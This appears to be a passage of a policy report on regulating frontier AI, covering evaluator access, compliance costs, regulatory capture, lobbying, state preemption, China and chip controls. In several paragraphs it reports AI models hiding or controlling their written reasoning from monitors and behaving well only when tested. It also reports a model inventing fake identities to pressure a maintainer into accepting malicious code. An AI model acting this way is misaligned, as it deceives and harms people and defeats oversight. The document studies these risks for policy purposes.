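Evaluators may need still more access in future, because some of their methods are becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper concerns how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions or both, and it may block an action before it does harm.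 Many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. AISI had warned in May that monitoring could become harder, in *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. That report drew on 25 expert interviews and also considered audits before release and investigations after an accident. A regulator investigating an accident might therefore find little record of why an AI agent acted as it did.

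A benchmark of ability stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. Tests of alignment are even weaker. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks.

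Careful public testers can also have accidents. Bot Mutiny reports that during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

A law that depends on a test result can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, five of which are dangerous, and the test catches four and passes one. Later, models learn to behave well when tested, and the same test catches only two of the five. The regulator now records two failures instead of four, so the industry looks safer even though three dangerous models have passed instead of one.

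Changing who bears the burden of proof doesn't make up for weak safety tests. If a developer must show that its model is safe and no test can show it, the regulator has to block nearly every model or accept weak evidence. If the regulator must instead show that a model is dangerous, it has to let nearly every model through. Legislators can reduce the damage by writing the aim into the law, letting an agency replace tests that no longer work, and treating a good test result as one piece of evidence among several.

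### Small teams facing large companies

Governments have few people who can design the new tests. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, about as much as OpenAI expects to spend on computing power in one day of 2026. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, equal to less than two hours of that spending.

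Lower pay makes it harder for public institutes to recruit. AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered researchers up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares that have since made many employees rich. A public institute can offer a sense of purpose and access to several companies' models, but it will lose some people it wants to keep.

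Private evaluators are small too. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that rapid development and the sharply rising cost of computing power were putting pressure on researchers who evaluate frontier models. Long agent tests can require a lot of computation, so evaluators without much money may have to rely on free tokens from the companies they are judging.

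These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. A supervisor doesn't need as many people as the bank it supervises, because the bank has to produce the accounts. Twenty good evaluators at each of the five or so American frontier developers would make a staff of about 100. A government could afford that, though it may be hard to find enough people with the right skills. A legislature could require developers to supply the computing power for tests, or charge them a levy so that evaluators could buy it elsewhere.

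### Assessments on a schedule

Evaluators could also use their time better if they assessed each company's best internal models at regular intervals, whether or not the company plans to sell them, instead of doing the main examination just before a release. METR piloted this approach in February and March 2026.

When evaluators test a model before release, the company has a launch date and its competitors may be about to launch, so giving the evaluators another month is expensive. The test also comes too late to cover internal use, and never happens if the company doesn't release the model. Regular assessments don't delay a product, and they let evaluators compare each quarter's findings with the last. Evaluators can also look at the whole company, including its monitoring and security.

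Suppose evaluators visited the hypothetical developer at the end of March and the end of June. In March they would find that the model could read the whole codebase, and they could ask what the company planned to allow next. They would learn of the May permissions in June, no sooner than California's office would under SB 53, but they would see the logs instead of the company's summary. Requiring the company to tell evaluators immediately about any major new permission would remove most of the delay.

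Regular assessments can't entirely replace checks before release. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability three weeks after a company publishes a model's weights, it is too late to withhold them. Release also gives the model to people the company can't supervise. Regular assessments suit risks that arise inside the company, but a check before release is still the better protection against misuse by outsiders.

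### Rules that need less measurement

Some useful duties don't require anybody to know how capable a model is. A law could require a developer to log everything its internal models do, keep those logs for several years, and have two named people approve any new permission. An inspector could check all this without specialist skills. The July attack might have been easier to stop if somebody had been required to explain the traffic that engineers saw in May. But a company can comply with such rules without becoming much safer, for example if an engineer approves 200 training runs a day, probably without reading about any of them.

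Inspectors who stay on site are likely to notice more than visitors with a checklist, because they can see how people actually work and learn whom to ask. Solaiman warns that access is of little use without expertise in the systems under review, and that evaluators who use inconsistent methods produce results that nobody can compare. Governments could rotate inspectors between companies to keep them from growing too close to their hosts, but some of the inspectors' knowledge would be lost with each move.

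Regulators can use AI as well. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about six years of full-time work. AI can do the first reading in far less time and pass the suspicious records to a person. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic to analyse data. *AI auditing AI* (2025), a commentary in Route Fifty, argues that people can't keep up with AI systems unaided. It recommends using other AI systems to check them, with people making the final judgement, but also notes that some people already rely on AI too much.

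A regulator will probably get its AI from one of the companies it regulates. Using a competitor's model, or an open-weight model on government computers, would reduce the risk that the tool favours its maker. Officials could also plant known problems in the records and count how many the tool finds. They would have to repeat this test often, since AISI's findings suggest that a monitor that works on today's agents may miss more next year.

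American administrative law limits how much an agency could leave to such a tool. Courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored important evidence or did not adequately explain its reasoning, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when officials dropped a rule on car safety restraints. An official who could say only that the software gave a model a high risk score would have trouble defending the decision in court. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates but generally not to outside bodies, unless Congress has allowed it. It is unclear how that ruling would apply to software rented from a private company.

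People must also be able to challenge the evidence used against them. Houston's schools once scored teachers with a private company's secret formula and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' constitutional claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. A developer ordered to stop a training run could make the same complaint if the regulator relied on an AI whose findings the developer couldn't check.

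An agency would be safest using AI to search records, find inconsistencies and draft questions, while a named official makes the decisions and gives reasons that the company can contest. This would slow the agency down, but in an emergency, such as a model attacking other companies' servers overnight, the official could issue a temporary order based on an AI alert and review the evidence fully the next day.

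## Whether regulation strengthens the companies it regulates

Some critics doubt that new rules would weaken the largest AI developers. They give two reasons, which people often confuse. First, a rule that costs every company the same amount is a heavier burden on small companies, so it can reduce competition even if everyone involved meant well. Second, companies may come to steer the rules, or the officials who enforce them, in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. For example, a regulator that learns about frontier AI mostly from the companies it supervises may come to see the industry as they do. Either problem can occur without the other, because a rule can ruin start-ups even if no lobbyist influenced it, and lobbyists can win a rule so weak that it costs companies nothing.

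### What compliance costs

Writing a safety framework takes roughly as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated the cost of building the kind of quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk products. Building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. At the top of that range, the first year would cost about €400,000 including maintenance, or roughly half a million dollars with some allowance for inflation.

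A frontier developer would probably pay much more. If it needed 20 specialists at $500,000 each, compliance would cost $10 million a year. The table compares both figures with the revenue of three imaginary companies.

| Yearly revenue | $500,000 programme | $10 million programme | Heavier duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% of revenue | 200% | No |
| Just over $500 million | 0.1% | 2% | Yes |
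| $20 billion | 0.0025% | 0.05% | Yes |

Without a revenue threshold, the $10 million programme would put the smallest company out of business. California's threshold exempts that company from all but the lighter duties. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the law for exempting start-ups. Among the companies subject to the heavier duties, the smallest pays 2% of its revenue, 40 times the share that the largest pays, but this is unlikely to close a business that can afford to train a frontier model.

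The cost claim is stronger against a law that sets its threshold by computation alone. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected to a cutoff of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. He said it could burden smaller developers and favour well-funded ones. A rough calculation supports his objection. A training run of that size takes about 7 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. A $10 million compliance programme would add about 70% to that cost, but less than 1% to the cost of a run 100 times as large. The EU's AI Act uses the 10^25 figure without a revenue test, though its Code of Practice allows simpler methods for small companies.

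Delay can hurt a small company more than paperwork does. Suppose a licensing law makes a start-up with a year's worth of cash wait 90 days before selling its only product. The start-up spends about a quarter of its cash waiting, while a large developer can keep earning money from its older models.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Economists have measured these effects for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17% on an index that adds up the squares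 of market shares. (If two equal companies moved to a 70–30 split, the index would rise by 16%.) Google and Facebook increased their market share relative to other suppliers. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on small businesses. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law had led to the removal of about a third of available apps. The number of new apps fell by half.

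Frontier AI laws should do less damage of this kind because they cover fewer companies than the GDPR, which applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a two-person app company. But the website owners in the first study were choosing suppliers, and they may have trusted big suppliers to comply. A hospital buying an AI system might likewise insist on a developer that has passed an audit. A start-up exempt from the law would then have to pay for an audit anyway or lose the sale.

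### How companies steer rules

The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of capture, wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

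Companies can lobby legislators and officials or spend money on elections. They can also influence officials who hope to work for them later. Dean Ball moved from the White House to OpenAI, and Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI's predecessor before he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Such moves don't show misconduct, since few people have the expertise that both governments and companies need. But that scarcity also gives companies influence, because officials without their own experts have to rely on the industry's.

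Ball stresses that capture need not involve corruption, and that AI companies are not the only ones who might attempt it. Lawyers, media companies, universities and health-care providers stand to lose business to AI, and they could press a central regulator to protect them from it, whether or not that made anyone safer.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. So they were less concerned than Sacks is about rules that shut out competitors.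 Because the study relies on what these experts have noticed, it can't show how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

Some lobbying fits the experts' description. Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) describes a draft bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would waive federal rules for AI companies while they tested and developed products. The draft reflected requests from leading technology companies.

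Anthropic's lobbying is harder to classify, because the company wanted some regulation but helped to weaken the strongest bill available, California's SB 1047. In a post on 7 December 2026, summarised in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Dario Amodei described his part in several bills. In 2024 he thought California's governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large developer stayed neutral. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, and drafted most of a letter proposing amendments. Legislators then removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, as Anthropic had suggested, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

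Since then, Amodei says, Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states and played a key role in the Illinois law, which requires outside audits. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report that the three senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, which would have strengthened it. But it also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models, and leaving out that power would have weakened the bill. A single company was apparently able to hold up an agreement between the Senate's Republican leader and a senior Democrat.

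### What $79 million bought

In the 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

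More than a quarter of that went on one primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future also failed in the competitive race where it spent the most. A Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost despite the $4.8 million its committees had spent on her.

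The networks' success rate may overstate their influence, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office counted 25 primary wins among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by July. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

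Donors may care less about any one result than about what other politicians conclude from it. The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished opponents and rewarded allies in both parties in 2024. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, that doesn't appear in the election returns, so the defeats don't show that the money had no influence. The two networks also partly offset each other. One backed Bores against the other, but a legislator who annoyed both would have no such support.

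Voters can't always tell who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to Public First's committees, had more than $50 million in April, and federal election law doesn't require it to name its donors. The only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic says its money can't be used for elections.

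### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it convinced a federal court that a catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft took its casualty and damage thresholds from California law. The draft would count only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developer's control, and no other agency could suspend a model. It would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

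Independent evaluators would check each developer, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the developer. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

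Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including provisions on security, containment failures and automated research that were better than those the FRONTIER Act had in July. He thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. That is plausible given the events of February and June, but the draft is still self-serving. A company with good reason to fear an abusive order can still write a law that makes justified orders too hard to get.

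Anthropic at first defended the contents of its draft bill as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, promised to rewrite the passage on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". He said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, but defended the role of the courts, arguing that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that officials must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, and that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

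In his December post, Amodei said the draft was an attempt to turn Anthropic's policy framework into legal language at the request of some congressional offices. He took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the text, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. Critics asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws at all.

The draft is good evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the law in its own interest, but not evidence of capture. Congress has not adopted it, and the three federal proposals that followed took the opposite position on both blocking models and overriding state laws.

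### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Sacks attacked the same draft from the other side. In October he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei published his broader plan, which included a waiting period and a power to block models, and Sacks called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). A whole industry asking for rules is a fair reason for suspicion.

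Part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. If every leading developer has to wait equally long, the one in front keeps its lead, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model that November. Companies with large safety teams could also host evaluators more easily than newcomers could.

But the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would face few of its costs until it had nearly caught up. Anthropic would be subject to the blocking power before almost anybody else, and no company can count on friendly officials, as Anthropic learned in 2026. A company that wanted rules mainly to keep out rivals would more likely ask for expensive paperwork for everyone than for a power to block its own next model. The charge applies much more to a low computation threshold than to the rest of the plan.

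The same question applies to Sacks's own preferences, since he is a venture capitalist and start-up investors gain from light rules. He has praised the White House Accord, which carries no penalties. If capture means rules that suit the companies they apply to, the Accord fits that definition at least as well as Amodei's plan.

### Keeping rules honest

A threshold is the simplest protection for small companies, but a fixed one goes out of date as computation gets cheaper. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring a model's autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced systems in the industry, and keeping small and open-source projects free of heavy compliance. A relative measure keeps the rules focused on the leading developers. But a model that could help somebody make a weapon last year doesn't become harmless because other models have improved, so a law would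 still need a fixed limit for the most dangerous abilities.

Cooling-off periods can make a future job at a regulated company less tempting. Under American law, a senior bank examiner may not work for a bank within a year of supervising it. A similar rule would be appropriate for evaluators who work inside AI companies, but it would make recruitment harder, since a year away from frontier research is a long time and the government already pays less. Mehta suggests letting developers' staff serve temporarily in groups that respond to dangerous findings, provided they stay out of cases involving their own employer.

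Regulators can hire their own experts with public money, or with a levy on the industry if companies can't choose which regulator they pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders could choose their federal supervisor by changing their legal form, and the supervisors relied on fees from the lenders. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to an agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished the agency.

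Open proceedings help only if people outside the industry take part. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on public comments, cites a study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies changed rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Governments could pay independent researchers and consumer groups to respond in as much technical detail as companies.

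Congressional offices had been reading Anthropic's draft in private. When Politico published it, the publicity led the company to promise changes within days. American lobbyists must report which issues they work on and how much they spend, but not the text they hand to legislators. A rule requiring them to publish that text would cost very little and would let outsiders see, before Congress votes, which company wrote which clause.

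## Whether one state or country can bind a worldwide industry

A legislature can bind only the people and companies within its jurisdiction, but an AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. Opponents of local rules say that a strict law will push development elsewhere or let a rival take the lead. Supporters reply that developers will accept strict rules to keep selling in a large market.

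### Leaving a market

A company that moves its head office from San Francisco to Austin might still be subject to California's SB 53. The law covers anyone who trains a large enough model, and its definition of a developer does not mention where the training happens. To avoid the law, a company might have to stop doing business with California's roughly 39 million residents.

The European Union has a larger market and more experience using it to influence companies elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide. Bradford expects this mainly when the market is big, the regulator is capable, the customers can't move, and selling one product everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version for each place.

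AI fits that last condition only in part. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a duty to test a model during training tends to benefit everyone who later uses it. But a company can easily switch off a finished product in one country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its image-handling models from European users.

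A company will leave a market if complying with its rules costs more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in Europe. It would readily pay $10 million for audits to keep selling there. But if Europe told it to stop training for a year, it might lose more than $4 billion to its rivals, and it would do better to leave. The threat of losing market access is therefore a good way to enforce disclosure and testing rules but a poor way to enforce a long pause. It also gives a regulator little power over a model that the company never sells.

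### The American fight over preemption

American politicians are having the same argument about their own states. President Trump called for a single national rulebook in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups. He also complained that some state laws forced ideological bias into models or regulated conduct beyond the state's borders.

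A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump applied indirect pressure. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Agencies would also consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law.

The complaint about start-ups has little force against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, since all three reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about borders is not very strong either. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

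In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. This was the only state law Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so a ruling on that claim wouldn't settle whether a state may regulate the development of frontier models. By June, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

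Congress could override state laws directly, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a pause on state AI laws, and an attempt to put similar language in a defence bill failed that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. In March 2026 the White House argued more narrowly that states could go on enforcing general laws but should not regulate AI development, because it was "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

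Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a similar distinction in June in the Great American AI Act, the draft that later produced the FRONTIER Act. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross state lines. Their draft would override any state law that specifically targets AI model development for a period of three years. It would leave in place general laws, common-law claims, and state laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. In exchange, large developers would face federal disclosure duties, licensed auditors, and fines of up to $1 million a day.

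The sponsors had a reasonable complaint about some state laws. California's AB 2013, for instance, makes developers of every size publish a summary of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would replace that law with duties for frontier developers only.

But development is hard to separate from deployment when a company uses a model only internally. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier sections lets its unreleased model launch training runs in May. A state could call this deployment, while the company could call it development and claim that federal law protected it. If Congress had passed the draft in March 2027 and a court agreed with the company, no state could regulate the practice through a law on AI development until March 2030. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without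 narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors did narrow it. In July they still promised a uniform national standard, but only for catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and this gained the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The change did much less to protect the frontier laws, which mainly cover risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The July bill would still override state laws that placed new duties on developers in those areas, according to BillTrack50.

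The summer's incidents strengthened the states' position. In September ARI and its allies urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. In November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised that their bill would be "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Even the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, unlike the July bill, would not override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act is still a draft and has not been introduced, but Newsweek notes that its preemption clause could conflict with the bills California legislators introduced on 7 December.

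With a federal minimum, a company could face several sets of rules, but it could often follow the strictest one everywhere. So far, even the strictest rules have not been very demanding, as CSIS found that the toughest state bills had failed and that the ones that passed mirrored what the industry already did. The case for a single national rule is much stronger with California's SB 27, because its limits on research computing would let state officials help decide how fast the whole country's industry moves.

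### What China requires of its developers

The race argument is less persuasive when the rival country regulates its own developers, as China does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities, in practice before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

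The assessment mostly concerns a model's outputs. In 2024 guidance, a Chinese standards committee told companies to test a model with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Answers are unacceptable if, for example, they undermine the state or "core socialist values". The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in China, so they wouldn't cover the hypothetical developer's unreleased model, just as the EU AI Act might not. Regulators had proposed tougher rules that spring and softened them before they took effect, so the Chinese government, too, seems to worry about slowing its companies.

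On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

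If a licence for open-source exports applied to new models, Chinese officials could stop a release before it became irreversible, a power that few Western regulators have. They might use it to keep a dangerous hacking tool off the internet, or equally to keep a good model from foreign competitors. The second use would weaken one of the few market checks on American developers.

China regulates its AI developers, and they have stayed within months of the frontier despite having to clear their products with the state. This is some evidence that a country can require a check before release and remain competitive. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, since filtering political speech doesn't slow research as a mandatory wait would. A public register of chatbots also wouldn't reveal a secret military programme.

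How much of its lead a country would lose by adopting a safety rule depends mostly on how long the rule delays development. Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would shorten the lead by about two months. Government testers think the best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months. On those figures, the United States could adopt the waiting period on its own and probably keep some of its lead, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

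### Chips and data centres

Companies can move lawyers and engineers between countries, but they can't easily move a data centre or find another source of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain for AI chips with the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. Large training runs would also be difficult to hide at the scale Belfield estimated for 2030, when the largest might use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

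A government could use this to enforce a rule. Belfield proposes that developers notify officials of a large training run, later submit evidence that it was acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. Owners of large data centres would report how customers used them. Auditors could check those reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing. A company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate the newest chips.

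Recent American chip controls give some idea of the leverage one country can have. Chinese developers had been getting around export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad. A fine under any of the state laws would slow a developer much less.

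This leverage works on the most advanced models but is weaker on less advanced ones. Chips that a company already owns will keep working for years. Small models soon match the previous year's most advanced ones, so a limit on large clusters would delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms replaced computing power, or if companies could spread a training run across many small sites. An auditor who knows that a chip is busy still can't tell whether it is serving customers or training a successor model.

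The larger weakness is political. The US government controls more of the chip supply chain than any other government, so it could bind American developers and many foreign ones if it chose to. No other government could easily use chips to bind American developers, because the Netherlands and Taiwan, which each control a vital step, rely on the United States for their defence. The more the US government restricts chips to hold China back, the more reason China has to build its own, and once it does, the threat of a cutoff would no longer be effective.

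### Declarations and an inspection agency

An agreement between governments could cover developers that no single country can reach. The table applies the four questions about external checks to three current efforts and the agency Belfield proposes.

| Effort | Detect a problem | Challenge the decision | Stop the system | Reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Partly, through testing and shared alerts | No procedure | No | No |
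| UN Secretary-General's request | Only if governments create the oversight he wants | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Manchester Compact | Planned, through disclosure and independent checks | Unclear | No power announced | No power announced |
| Belfield's inspection agency | Yes, through audits and inspections | Yes, by refusing certification | Indirectly, by cutting off new chips | No |

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could be useful, since other companies might have checked their own test environments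 sooner if OpenAI had warned them in May about the traffic its engineers had seen. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A secretary-general can't compel governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the matter.

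Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to a statement from his office on 30 November. The G20 has a major advantage over the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a much milder declaration. Britain said that text lacked "practical clarity", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, and negotiators could fairly judge Britain's own compact by the same standard. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so slow negotiations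 could leave Britain without a domestic law as well.

Belfield proposes a much stronger measure, an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set safeguards and check whether each country enforced them on its developers. Under a separate treaty, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Tracking the chips would require unique identification numbers, a registry and random audits.

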